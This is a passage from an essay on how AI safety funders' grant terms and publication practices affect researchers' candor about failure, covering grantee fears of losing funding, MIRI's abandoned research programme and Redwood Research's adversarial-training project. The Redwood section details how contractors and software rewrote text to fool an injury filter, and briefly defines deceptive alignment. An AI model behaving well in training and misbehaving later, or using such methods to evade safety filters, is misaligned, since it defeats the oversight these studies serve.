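Hits-based giving also gives a funder little need to list its failures. In *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a fundraising post for a programme that lets chosen individuals give out money, Manifund argued that a few successes can prove the programme's value because giving is hits-based. One of its examples was Timaeus, a research group that got its first $143,000 through the programme in 2023 and later merged into Resolution, the alignment organisation to which Coefficient Giving granted $160 million. This is a reasonable argument to make to donors, but part of the evidence is a larger funder's approval, which is not a research result.

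### When publishing makes grantees share less

Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare grantmaking, has said that his team used to publish grantees' applications by default, with their permission. He found that this significantly limited what grantees were willing to write, or else forced them to write a second application for the public. Opponents also used the published applications. The meat industry cited the *Guardian*'s proposal for funding to report on factory farming as evidence that the newspaper was biased and only interested in the money.

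Bollard's account is evidence that public and private candor can conflict. If a funder publishes what grantees tell it, the public can read more of what they disclose, but they disclose less. He gave the same reason for keeping his team's public write-ups short, saying that groups would share less confidential information if they knew it would end up online. He also mentioned the time it takes to agree on wording with the grantee, and doubted that many people would read longer write-ups or act on them.

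This evidence is only one grantmaker's recollection, without a count of what grantees left out, and he was explaining why his team publishes little. Farm animal welfare groups also face an industry looking for material to use against them, whereas a team testing a way to detect deception in language models usually does not. And applications are written before there are results, so Bollard's experience isn't directly about admitting failure. But a group that expected its investigator to publish notes of a check-in call would probably also be more careful about what it said, particularly if other funders might read them.

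Open Philanthropy's rules for grant pages gave grantees some control too. An investigator could send the draft page to the grantee, who could suggest corrections. From 2023, most pages about grants to individuals left out the person's name. An older policy allowed Open Philanthropy to write very little about a grant if the grantee was uncomfortable with what it wanted to share. These rules protect people from embarrassment and sometimes from danger, but they also make a grant page unlikely to include a frank account of a failed project.

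Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, makes a similar case for privacy. Its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* says that Longview sends reports on its private funds directly to donors rather than publishing them, and that this allows the funds to support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". That may well be true, but if so, researchers are least likely to hear about the results of the projects that are most likely to fail.

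### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Resolution is a useful test of how grant terms affect candor, because it has publicly said it may find mostly bad news. It announced its grant in July 2026, about a month after launching. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Berger called the grant Coefficient Giving's "biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, leads the organisation, which plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It wants theoretical as well as experimental grounds for believing that an AI system will behave safely in situations its developers can't control, and it plans to use AI systems for much of the research.

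Resolution describes the grant as a $108 million base plus a further $52 million, about a third of the total, that depends on hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is initially the only funder. The stated purpose is to speed up progress towards alignment that people can be more confident in, "or to find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard".

Some of this should make candor easier. As described, neither condition on the $52 million mentions research results, so a proof that a favoured method can't work would not by itself cost Resolution the money. An obstacle counts as part of what the funder is paying for. Resolution is also spreading its money over several lines of research, which it called bets "all of which could fail" in its launch post. A small group with one idea may not survive its failure, but Resolution can close one line and continue with the others.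 Its default is to publish openly and quickly, after checking whether a result could be misused.

The conditions could still matter indirectly. Recruiting is harder if the public thinks an organisation's main ideas have stopped working. An organisation that abandons a line of experiments may also need less computing power, at least for a while, and so have a weaker claim to the conditional money. These effects are speculative and would be much smaller than those of a condition tied to positive results.

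Resolution's need for funding after this grant probably matters more. At its launch, it hoped to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million if it could show "successful exploration of many parallel research investigations". A well-run investigation that ends in an obstacle could count as successful exploration. When it announced the grant, Resolution said instead that it would seek larger sums from a mixture of funders "once we demonstrate success with semiautomated alignment theory and empirics". This may only be a looser wording of the same condition, but if donors take it literally, Resolution will have to show them that its research method works.

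It would then be safer for Resolution to report some obstacles than others. A proof that a whole family of alignment methods must fail would be an important result, and also an argument for spending more on alignment. But if Resolution finds that its automated research produces convincing mistakes that its staff can't catch, that is a reason to give the next $1 billion to someone else. Resolution acknowledged this second possibility in its launch post, writing that it is not confident automation will work in time and that mistakes in work guided by research taste can be very hard to catch. This is easier to admit before the work starts than two years later, with 80 staff to pay. By then, an organisation might feel pressure to describe its own failure as a discovery about how hard alignment is, and outsiders could find it difficult to tell the two apart.

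Resolution says independence is one reason it didn't join an AI company. If it found only obstacles, it wrote, "We might need to yell". This is a good argument for staying outside AI companies, which have products to sell. Coefficient Giving, Resolution's only funder, has no product that bad news about alignment would hurt, and it may welcome such news. But independence from the companies doesn't show how freely Resolution could criticise Coefficient Giving or tell it that the grant had been a mistake.

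The structure also creates some of the same incentives inside the organisation. Research directors will have substantial autonomy but will report to Irving, who will presumably have to decide which lines of research to expand. A director whose approach has failed would then be in much the same position as a grantee seeking renewal. Irving has an advantage over an outside funder, because he will work alongside the directors and can see more of what they try.

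### Other funders, and whether they remember

In a public question session in December 2020, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that the fund tended to set a higher bar for renewals than for first grants. The fund was willing to support projects that would probably not work out, but would not want to renew a grant that was clearly not working. Another manager, Oliver Habryka, said the fund lacked the capacity to evaluate a growing organisation well enough to justify giving it $1 million, or even $500,000, a year. He wanted to help projects reach a point where other funders would support them. The next funder's opinion could therefore matter more to a successful young group than the fund's own.

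The Long-Term Future Fund published outcomes for some of its grants. Drawing on a student's progress report, its March 2024 payout report noted that he had produced several new publications, won places on four of the six PhD programmes he applied to and would not need all the money (Long-Term Future Fund, 2024). The fund could report a failed project just as easily, in a paragraph that would take only a few minutes to write. But the student supplied this information himself, so how much readers learned about a failure would still depend on the grantee's candor.

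The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) describes its approach as hits-based giving. It has no reporting requirements of its own and generally does not track what grantees do after a grant, although the organization that pays the money may ask for reports. It brings new recommenders into each annual round and tells applicants that different people will probably assess them if they reapply. A group whose project failed therefore has little reason to fear that the fund will remember the failure. But the group also has no regular chance to explain the failure in private, and new recommenders will rely on the next application, public information and what they hear from others. A published postmortem could affect their decision more than it would affect that of an investigator who already knew what had happened.

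The AI Risk Mitigation Fund favours applicants with a record of valuable work and accepts a high risk of failure. Two criteria in its *Our grantmaking process* could help an honest grantee. The fund values grants for the information they provide to itself and other grantmakers, so a project that failed but settled a question could count as money well spent. Its example of a grant made partly for this reason, to the video maker Robert Miles, was a success. The fund also wants to promote "high-integrity behavior (academic and otherwise)".

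A newer fund plans to publish more. In August 2026, EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, which mostly makes grants below $150,000. It describes its funding as "tolerant of failure" and expects most grants to return little or nothing. It plans quarterly public reports with totals across its grants, an assessment of their impact, and write-ups of a representative selection. Few other funders offer such totals, which could show how often projects fail without exposing anyone. Researchers would need more detail than the totals provide to avoid repeating a failed experiment.

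A funder can reward a grantee's candor only if it still exists, and still remembers, when the grantee applies again. The Transformative AI Fund is replacing the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund is closing too, and that both closing funds intend to make a final round of grants in late 2026. Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the new fund has a different name so that donors and applicants will judge its team on its own record. This is fair to donors, but a researcher who admitted a failure to the old fund may now have to deal with people who never heard the explanation. Some of the former managers will, however, keep making grants elsewhere. Coefficient Giving has made AI grants since 2015 and plans to keep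 growing, so it is better placed than these smaller funds to reward candor over several grants.

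## What evidence is there that people fear losing funding?

Since 2021, about a dozen people working on AI safety or related risks have said publicly that criticising funders or their circle could cost a researcher funding. Their accounts are good evidence that the fear exists but weaker evidence that funders punish critics. Hardly any of these people mentioned hiding failed research.

Most of these people belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what does the most good. Much of the philanthropic money and many of the staff in AI safety have come from the movement, so a researcher's funders, colleagues and friends may all know each other.

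### A paper that reviewers tried to stop

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two early-career researchers, published a critique of research on existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects). They argued that the field lacked a rigorous and safe methodology. AI is one of the main risks the field studies, and Open Philanthropy was one of the field's main funders.

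Cremer described the paper's history in a post announcing it. The paper had gone through 28 versions and about 20 reviewers, roughly half of whom the authors had picked because they expected them to be sceptical. Many reviewers gave careful help, but others, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication. Cremer attributed this largely to a fear of offending funders. These reviewers had told the authors privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

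Cremer added that she and Kemp did not know whether this concern was justified, and she did not report any request from Open Philanthropy. If her account is right, colleagues who are worried about their own grants or their institution's can put pressure on a critic without any action by the funder. Even a researcher who is willing to risk her own funding may still have to argue with these colleagues.

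Money may not explain all of the hostility. Cremer wrote that the best predictor of a reviewer's negative reaction was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. People often defend a movement they belong to even when they have no grant at stake, so we can't tell from her account whether the reviewers were acting out of loyalty or financial worry. She also said that many people thanked the authors privately and said they would not have dared to write the paper. Some agreed with its arguments but asked not to be named.

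William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, replied that it pained him to hear this. He offered to fund or otherwise support detailed criticism of the movement's ideas, or of the practical conclusions people draw from them, and said he would try to consider requests by the end of January. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Cremer's post, since a leading figure was publicly inviting criticism of his own ideas. But MacAskill was speaking for himself, not for Open Philanthropy, and he didn't mention failed research projects or criticism of a funder's decisions in his offer.

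### Ten authors without names

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been another large donor to these causes, collapsed in November 2022. Two months later, about ten people anonymously published a critique of effective altruism more than 20,000 words long. Most of them worked on existential risk, and most were in precarious grant-funded jobs or living on savings while they applied for grants. They said that signing the critique would endanger their careers, their access to the movement's events and offices, and their chances of ever getting funding again.

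These authors thought the movement welcomed small technical corrections but resisted criticism of its leading figures and basic methods. They accepted that funders were sincere in saying they valued disagreement, but found it hard to rely on this because of which projects got money, how similar the grantmakers' backgrounds were, and how closely donors and leading scholars knew each other. They had also heard of people whose superiors discouraged critical work.

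None of these observations shows a critic losing a grant. The evidence was presented as contextual, and a sceptic could explain most of it without assuming that funders punish critics. Still, someone who depends on grants has to decide what to say before any such case is known, and may reasonably not want to be the first.

One example comes from a 2022 contest that offered prizes for criticism of effective altruism. A contestant warned about the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires, including FTX's founder. The contestant published the warning despite fearing damage to their career, but did so under a pseudonym. The entry did not win a prize.

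Others in the movement found the fear puzzling. *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, written after FTX's collapse, describes its author's surprise each time he heard that people were reluctant to voice criticism. It attributes most such fears among well-meaning critics to imposter syndrome. It also argues for speaking up because, if a funder does turn down an accurate critic, other people can react only if they have seen both the criticism and the lack of funding. Outsiders usually can't tell why a funder turned someone down, however, which makes this less effective.

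### Omega's critique of Redwood Research

In 2023 a group calling itself Omega began publishing critiques of AI safety organisations that received more than $10 million a year. The first was about Redwood Research. Its authors included one technical researcher with more than four years' experience and one junior researcher. They wrote that they would have liked to sign it but thought doing so would be "professionally unwise".

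Omega did not say whom they feared. Their second critique, also anonymous, was of Conjecture, a company backed by venture capital. Fear of Open Philanthropy is therefore unlikely to fully explain their anonymity, and they may also have feared harm from colleagues.

Omega did describe unusually close ties between Redwood and its main funder, Open Philanthropy, which had provided about $20 million of the $21 million that Omega knew Redwood had received. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board, and another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker. Two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with another Open Philanthropy grantmaker. Redwood also ran Constellation, a shared office that Open Philanthropy paid for and where many of its staff worked.

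Omega's understanding was that Redwood had never written up a significant fraction of its research. It offered several reasons:

- Redwood did much of the work to decide what to study next, and thought that writing it up for outsiders would take too much time.
- Much of the unpublished work was, in Omega's impression, of fairly low quality.
- Some of Redwood's leaders worried that publishing weak papers could do harm.
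- Redwood had little need to publish in order to impress funders, because Open Philanthropy already knew its plans and its thinking.

The last of these has nothing to do with fear, and fits the earlier point that publishing doesn't help a group renew its funding once its funder knows the results. Omega objected that write-ups usually take only 10–20% of a project's time and that other laboratories could use the results to choose their own projects. Omega's account is plausible, but it rests on the impressions of anonymous outsiders. They admitted that the unpublished research was hard to evaluate, though some of their reviewers had seen parts of it.

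The critique also shows how candor about failure can hurt a group regardless of who funds it. Redwood's staff had said publicly that one of their main projects fell well short of its target. Omega quoted this admission, called the failure "wholly unsurprising", and argued that Redwood could have saved a lot of time and money by reading more of the literature and consulting specialists.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, replied that this way of judging research would make any ambitious programme look bad. After a project fails, he wrote, people can always tell a convincing story about why the failure was obvious. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem but should have noticed sooner that its approaches weren't working. Omega agreed that the choice of problem had not been the mistake and revised its post.

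In a later introduction to the series, Omega said it would be excited by rigorous negative results, because they could save other researchers from dead ends. It also calculated that $10 million pays for about 33 years of one person's work, and said readers should think significantly less of a group that had spent this much on several approaches without a success. Both positions are reasonable, but a group with three failures would find the second more relevant to its next grant.

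### Can anyone hold an anonymous critic to account?

Some readers objected to Omega's anonymity as much as to its conclusions. One argued in a separate post that people have a right to face their accusers, and that readers couldn't judge Omega's competence or find out what its authors stood to gain. Omega had told readers not to assume its authors had nothing to gain. The objector suggested that a small panel of trusted people could check the credentials, funding and biases of anonymous critics.

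The objector had apparently created a new account to write this. Another reader said that if people needed a throwaway account even to criticise an anonymous one, they must be more afraid than the reader had thought. The objector saw no inconsistency and offered to go through the same checks.

A panel like this could tell readers whether a critic was a rival for the same grants, a former employee or someone with no stake. But critics would have to trust the panel's members, who in a field this small might well have grants of their own to protect.

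Anonymity didn't protect the people writing as Omega from all the downsides of publishing criticism. In *Omega's Shortform*, the non-technical author said the critiques had taken many weekends and that the reaction to the second had been hard to take. Commenters seemed to suspect deception, and the author thought commenters might have been gentler with people whose names they knew. Oliver Habryka disagreed strongly with both critiques but said the field needed more of them, and offered to help.

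### What Muehlhauser and Habryka disagreed about

Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund managers quoted earlier, also runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates the discussion site LessWrong. In late 2024 he publicly discussed Open Philanthropy with Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI governance and policy team. The exchange is valuable because both men knew the funder well and wrote under their own names.

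Muehlhauser said that disagreement from grantees was "fine and normal". He wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI posed such a risk at all. He also warned against inferring anything from a rejection, because Open Philanthropy declined most of the opportunities it saw, for many different reasons, and most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong.

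Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy worked with people who were highly critical of it. But his "honest best guess" was that the donor, Good Ventures, was much less tolerant of critics, and that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could very much affect whether a grant went through. He thought criticising Open Philanthropy would also matter, but much less. Muehlhauser disputed several of Habryka's other claims in his reply but did not address this one.

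Both could be right, because they were mostly talking about different things. Thinking that Open Philanthropy overestimates the danger from AI means disagreeing with a premise, which is different from saying that Moskovitz, the donor, is doing harm with his money. The hundreds of funded dissenters Muehlhauser mentioned are good evidence that people can disagree with the funder's ideas and still get funding, but he did not say how many of them had criticised Moskovitz.

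He also didn't say how many dissenters had applied. A list of funded critics shows that criticism doesn't rule out a grant, but not whether it makes one less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of the 1,500 applicants who disagree with a funder get grants (20%), compared with 250 of the 500 who agree with it (50%). The funder could truthfully say that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it, despite their lower success rate. That gap might be fair if the applicants who agreed had better projects.

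Good Ventures pays a very high share of the grants recommended to it, but this isn't strong evidence against Habryka's account either. Open Philanthropy's staff would have had little reason to recommend a group they knew Good Ventures would refuse, so those refusals wouldn't appear in the figures. Habryka described something close to this in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast episode by Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton (2025). He said a project had to be obviously low-risk for Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode one-sided and said none of them was happy about it. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

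Criticising AI companies seems to be safer. In another 2024 discussion, Habryka thought that Open Philanthropy's grantees could criticise OpenAI freely and Anthropic at slight risk, though he labelled the discussion as partly speculative. Muehlhauser wrote that several grantees regularly criticised the leading companies and that he would like to see more of it. When people doubted the claim, he posted examples that a colleague had collected. Two of the critics turned out to work for a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded, and he corrected the mistake.

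### Has a critic actually lost a grant?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of an alignment group losing money from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving for criticising the funder. The best-known loss of funding is Lightcone's, and the reasons given for it were different.

In mid-2024, Good Ventures decided to stop funding several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving in total. According to Lightcone, which Pollock quotes in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone, and could not fund projects that did almost any amount of "rationality community building", even as a small part of their work. (The rationality community grew up around LessWrong and has a long-standing interest in clear reasoning and worry about AI.) Lightcone also believed that Open Philanthropy was avoiding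 anything that might damage Moskovitz's reputation too much.

Moskovitz agreed that reputation was a factor but said repeatedly that this description was too narrow. He also mentioned the limits on his time, energy and political influence, and said he felt responsible for what his money supported. He did not want to discover that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed. A commenter on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, who admitted knowing little about the background, thought the main motive was moral disagreement with views in that community rather than concern about how it looked.

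On any of these accounts, Lightcone lost the money because of its associations. That is different from losing it for criticism, and even more different from losing it for reporting a failed project. But it could still make other grantees careful. They learned that a group could lose its largest funder for reasons unrelated to the quality of its AI safety work, and that the rules were unclear. Lightcone itself found the exact boundaries confusing.

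In the discussion that followed, Habryka described a chilling effect among people at Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz accepted that, if Habryka had read their feelings correctly, there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended this and would try to reduce it. This is the donor's clearest acknowledgement that his decisions could make people hold back. However, he was relying on Habryka's impression, and the two seem to have been discussing the funder's staff more than its grantees.

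Moskovitz also declined to discuss specific decisions. He said people used any extra information to attack him, so he would "choose to be less legible instead". When a donor gives fewer reasons, a grantee who has criticised him and then loses a grant can't tell whether the two are connected, and neither can observers. His choice is still easy to sympathise with, since he was answering critics in his own time and many donors would not have answered at all.

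A commenter on *lukeprog's Quick takes*, a thread Muehlhauser started, argued that a funder this important to a field needs to be fairly open about what it won't fund, so that other people can adjust. Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself a suitable funder for some right-of-centre AI policy work, a limit his first post had not mentioned. He called the boundaries fuzzy and said his team found other donors for such work.

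There is also some evidence that groups can survive losing Good Ventures' funding. Muehlhauser wrote that in the previous year Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. He stressed that these donors were independent and turned down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. But Habryka thought that most of the grants Good Ventures wouldn't make never found another funder.

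By 2026, Coefficient Giving was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. A group that Good Ventures won't support can therefore reach other donors through the same grantmakers. But a group that has fallen out with those grantmakers may worry that it has lost more than one funder. Public testimony from 2026 on whether grantees worry about this is hard to find, and nearly all the accounts above date from before other funders began to expand their giving quickly.

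### Nobody seems to have asked the researchers

No one appears to have published a survey of AI safety researchers on whether concern about funding affects what they say. Researchers have surveyed medical scientists and charity staff about similar pressures, and later sections describe the results.

No one can say how common the fear is without a survey. People with a grievance are more likely to write a post than people who are content, which makes the fear look more widespread than it is. But the most frightened people may say nothing even anonymously, since colleagues can sometimes recognise a writer from small details. Omega left out some of its evidence for this reason. Cremer heard privately from many people who agreed with her, but she gave no number, and she would have heard more from supporters than from people who had never felt any pressure.

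The funder could not easily find out whether its grantees fear losing funding by asking them, because those who do would have the most reason to deny it. An outside organisation could promise anonymity and ask separate questions about criticising a funder, criticising a colleague's work and reporting one's own failed project. It could also ask what people had left out of a report or paper in the past year, since general questions about fear may mostly measure how people feel about the funder.

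Such a survey might find much less fear about admitting failure. A researcher who reports that a method didn't work isn't accusing anyone, and the funder has said for years that it expects failures. No grantee in these accounts admits to hiding a failed experiment to protect a grant, or describes a colleague who did. People who had done so would be unlikely to volunteer it, so this is only slight evidence that it doesn't happen.

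The two kinds of silence probably overlap when a failure reflects badly on the funder. Suppose a grant investigator persuaded Open Philanthropy to back a research agenda against the advice of specialists, and the agenda then failed for the reasons the specialists had given. An honest postmortem would have to say so, which would amount to public criticism of the investigator's judgement. A group afraid to criticise its funder might leave that out or not publish at all.

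Fear can keep people quiet even when it is mistaken. In the earlier worked example, a group with no other possible funder hides its failure if it believes disclosure would cut its chance of renewal by 20 percentage points, even if the true cut is only 2 points. Other groups then don't see a grantee report a failure and keep its funding, so they have no reason to correct the same mistake.

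## What did MIRI and Redwood Research say when their main projects fell short?

At least two alignment groups have said publicly that a main project failed, and both have since received millions more from the same funder or its main donor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced its failure in December 2020, and Redwood Research did so in September 2022. Open Philanthropy supplied most of both groups' money, so each had a lot of funding to lose.

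### MIRI's private research programme

MIRI was founded in 2000 and turned to the alignment problem around 2003. In 2017 it began a new line of research, which became its largest. Developers usually train AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a network in many small steps to improve its outputs. This can produce a very capable system whose internal workings nobody understands. MIRI wanted a different foundation for building AI that would make a system's thinking transparent enough to align.

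In December 2019 MIRI said it was making steady progress but that its concrete results so far had been disappointing. A year later its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote much more bluntly that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed" (MIRI 2020). He meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

Part of the reason was slow progress. Soares thought that human-level AI might arrive fairly soon, and that at this pace the project would not be ready in time. He was less sure why progress had been slow. MIRI might have done the work badly, the problem might be very hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. Some people at MIRI still believed in the theory and planned to try to rescue the project. Others moved to different experiments, and some left.

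Soares risked MIRI's reputation by acknowledging that it may have done the work badly, though it is easier to mention a possible mistake than to describe an actual one.

Other researchers could learn very little from the announcement. MIRI kept most of its research private by default, and warned that what it did publish was unrepresentative. Outsiders knew that MIRI had lost hope in an approach, but not what it had built, which ideas it had tested or where they had failed. The same policy covered most of the research that MIRI had not given up on, so it was probably not a way of hiding this failure.

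### What the 2020 grant covered

In the same post, MIRI listed its 2020 support: $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. Open Philanthropy gave about 69% of the total. MIRI also said it would not hold a formal fundraiser that winter because it already had strong support and wanted more solid plans before making its case to donors.

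MIRI (2020) had announced in April that Open Philanthropy was giving it $7.7 million over two years, its largest grant to date. About $1.06 million more was still due from a 2019 grant. Together, these averaged $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of what MIRI expected to spend in 2020 and 2021. So when Soares announced the failure, Open Philanthropy had already promised most of MIRI's budget for the following year.

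Open Philanthropy described the grant as general support, so MIRI could spend it on any of its work, including whatever replaced the failed project. Its page about the grant mentions no conditions tied to results, but it also omits the two-year term, which we know only from MIRI. The grant also seems to have been secure against the loss of a funder. Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, was originally going to supply $1.46 million of it. When Open Philanthropy decided against working with him, other funders covered his part and MIRI received the full amount.

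| Date | What MIRI disclosed | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Began the new research | $3.75 million over three years from Open Philanthropy |
| February 2019 | | $2.65 million over two years from Open Philanthropy |
| December 2019 | Steady progress, disappointing concrete results | Held a fundraiser |
| February 2020 | | $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy |
| December 2020 | Main project "largely failed" | No fundraiser, with a year of the grant still to run |
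| 2021 | Scaled back alignment research | Further major support |
| 2023 | Moved towards policy and communications | |
| December 2025 | | $3.4 million from a fundraiser and matching grant |
| Early 2026 | | $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor |

MIRI received its largest grant about two months after publicly describing its results as disappointing. Good Ventures reported the 2019 grant as $2.65 million over two years, so the larger grant almost tripled the yearly amount. This mild public admission evidently did not stop the funder from giving much more.

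But Open Philanthropy had never strongly believed in MIRI's methods. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, it recalled giving MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the research agenda. It was not convinced that MIRI's approach was worth more than the alternatives, and it found the technical quality of the research hard to judge. In 2020 it still saw much the same pros and cons, and it set the size of the grant by combining committee members' judgements. The failure may therefore not have changed its view much. However, a funder that finds research hard to judge has to rely more on what the researchers tell it, so a frank statement from Soares could have had a large influence.

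### MIRI's funding after the failure

According to MIRI (2024), the support it received in 2020 and 2021 and a smaller research programme meant it did not need to raise more money for several years. It therefore didn't have to find out quickly how its statement had affected donations. Its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, and it expected to have $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years.

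Those reserves let MIRI argue for years that alignment research, including its own, was going too slowly, without having to persuade a funder to renew a grant. In 2023 it moved its main effort to policy and communications. It now wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence and supports only a small amount of technical alignment research in-house. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

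If MIRI wants to persuade people that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system, it can cite its own failed project as part of the evidence. A group that is still promoting an alignment method can't use a failure in the same way.

MIRI (2025) said it did not know how many of its past funders would support the new strategy. Its fundraiser that December, the first in six years, aimed for $6 million and raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors, plus a $1.6 million match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Past donors gave 62% of the $1.8 million, but the figures don't show how many others had stopped supporting MIRI.

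The larger gifts came afterwards. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Moskovitz, whose foundation had paid for most of the 2020 grant. His gift was about 61% of the $16.3 million MIRI raised in this period. Five years after announcing the failure, MIRI was again getting most of its new money from the same person. He may have been rewarding its honesty, but MIRI mostly did a different kind of work by then, and he could have liked the new strategy without having any opinion about the old one or how MIRI had reported on it.

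The gift also makes it less clear what Moskovitz will support. In 2024, Good Ventures stopped funding projects that build up the rationality community, which MIRI had spent years helping to establish. Either that limit never applied to MIRI's current work, or Moskovitz follows different rules in his own giving.

### How Redwood's injury filter worked

Redwood Research started in 2021 and had ten staff by October, when it held a public question session. Someone asked the team to imagine that it was 2027 and Redwood had spent hundreds of person-years without being useful, and to explain what had happened. A Redwood staff member's answer included bad execution, good execution of projects that failed anyway, and successful projects that turned out not to matter. The staff member was unsure whether a well-run project with a null result should count as a failure, since null results can be helpful,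 but said it would seem most like a failure if the team could have known the reason in advance. Omega later criticised Redwood's first main project on almost exactly that ground.

That project tested adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make an AI system fail, and developers then train the system on those inputs. The eventual aim was to prevent failures so serious that even one would be a catastrophe. As a simple stand-in, Redwood had a language model read three sentences of fan fiction and write a fourth, which was never to introduce an injury or make an existing one worse.

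In the system described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), one model proposed a sentence and a second, smaller model estimated the probability that it contained an injury. If the estimate was above about 0.2%, the system discarded the sentence and tried another. This filter rejected more than half of the proposed sentences, but human raters thought the accepted ones were nearly as good as unfiltered ones.

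The researchers first trained the filter on about 166,000 passages, most of which were harmless, with labels from contractors. They then added material from three kinds of attack:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 passages that were meant to contain an injury and still get past the filter.
- GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased these passages to produce 12,514 more.
- Contractors rewrote injurious passages with the help of software, which highlighted the words that most affected the filter's estimate and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904 passages.

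Ziegler and colleagues trained four filters on the same total number of passages to compare the attacks fairly. They tested the filters on about 100,000 ordinary passages, in which the unfiltered model had introduced an injury 2.4% of the time.

| Training material | Injuries missed out of 2,447 | Estimated injury rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages only | 2 | 0.0030% |
| Contractors' passages added | 3 | 0.0049% |
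| Paraphrases also added | 2 | 0.0034% |
| Software-assisted rewrites also added | 2 | 0.0022% |

The filter cut the injury rate by a factor of hundreds, but nearly all of the reduction came from ordinary training and the strict threshold. Adversarial training, the method Redwood was trying to test, made no measurable difference on ordinary text. With only two or three missed injuries per filter, the test could not have detected a small improvement.

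Adversarial training did help against deliberate attacks. Contractors using the software needed about 26 minutes to fool the final filter, compared with 13 minutes for one trained only on ordinary passages. The gain was real but small for a project that had hoped to make failures extremely rare.

### From "progress" to "too positive"

In a May 2022 blog post announcing the results, Redwood described its injury filter as highly reliable and said that adversarial training had made it more robust to all three attacks without making it worse on ordinary text. Redwood called this progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training and misbehaves later. The post gave the main numbers accurately, including the change from 13 to 26 minutes, but it misled readers, mostly through its emphasis.

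Oliver Habryka quickly asked in the comments whether the project had actually worked. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, and a doubling suggested to him that these techniques did not add much robustness. A Redwood researcher replied that he too had hoped for more, but that the filter was quite robust compared with normal machine learning models. He guessed that someone without the software would need at least several hours to find a clear failure.

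Redwood ran further experiments and published a postmortem in September. The team wrote that it had fallen well short of its target, that the tone of the first post had been "too positive", and that it regretted giving a misleading impression. It also added a notice to the top of the first post.

The new experiments made the results look worse. The filter had barely learned from the attacks. The team tested it on software-assisted rewrites that it had not trained on. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classed more than 99% of them as harmless, although contractors had labelled 79% of the rewrites in the training set as injurious.

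One member of the team then used the rewriting software to look for a blatant failure and found one in about 40 minutes. In the passage, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The filter put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the sentence through. The earlier guess of several hours was for people working without the software, so this result doesn't quite contradict it, but it does show that the filter wasn't robust.

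Redwood also lowered its estimate of how much the software helped. In an informal trial for the paper, one contractor had been about ten times faster with it. In a proper comparison, contractors were about twice as fast with it, at least for the borderline failures they were mostly finding.

The team offered several explanations in its postmortem and labelled them informed speculation. Redwood had asked contractors to push the filter's estimate as low as possible, so they wrote ambiguous passages in which an injury was barely implied, and the training data included few blatant ones. The team had updated the filter only once while using its best attack software, which let contractors repeat the same tricks. The filter also often failed because it was too small to understand the story. A larger model might have fixed that, but researchers would have learned little about alignment from it.

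For these reasons, Redwood did not think it had shown that adversarial training fails, since its own choices might have caused the shortfall. Another team could act on these explanations by rewarding contractors for finding blatant failures or by retraining the filter more often. MIRI's announcement covered a much larger effort but contained nothing as usable. Several of Redwood's explanations were about its own mistakes, though, which made them riskier to publish.

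### Karnofsky's seat on the board

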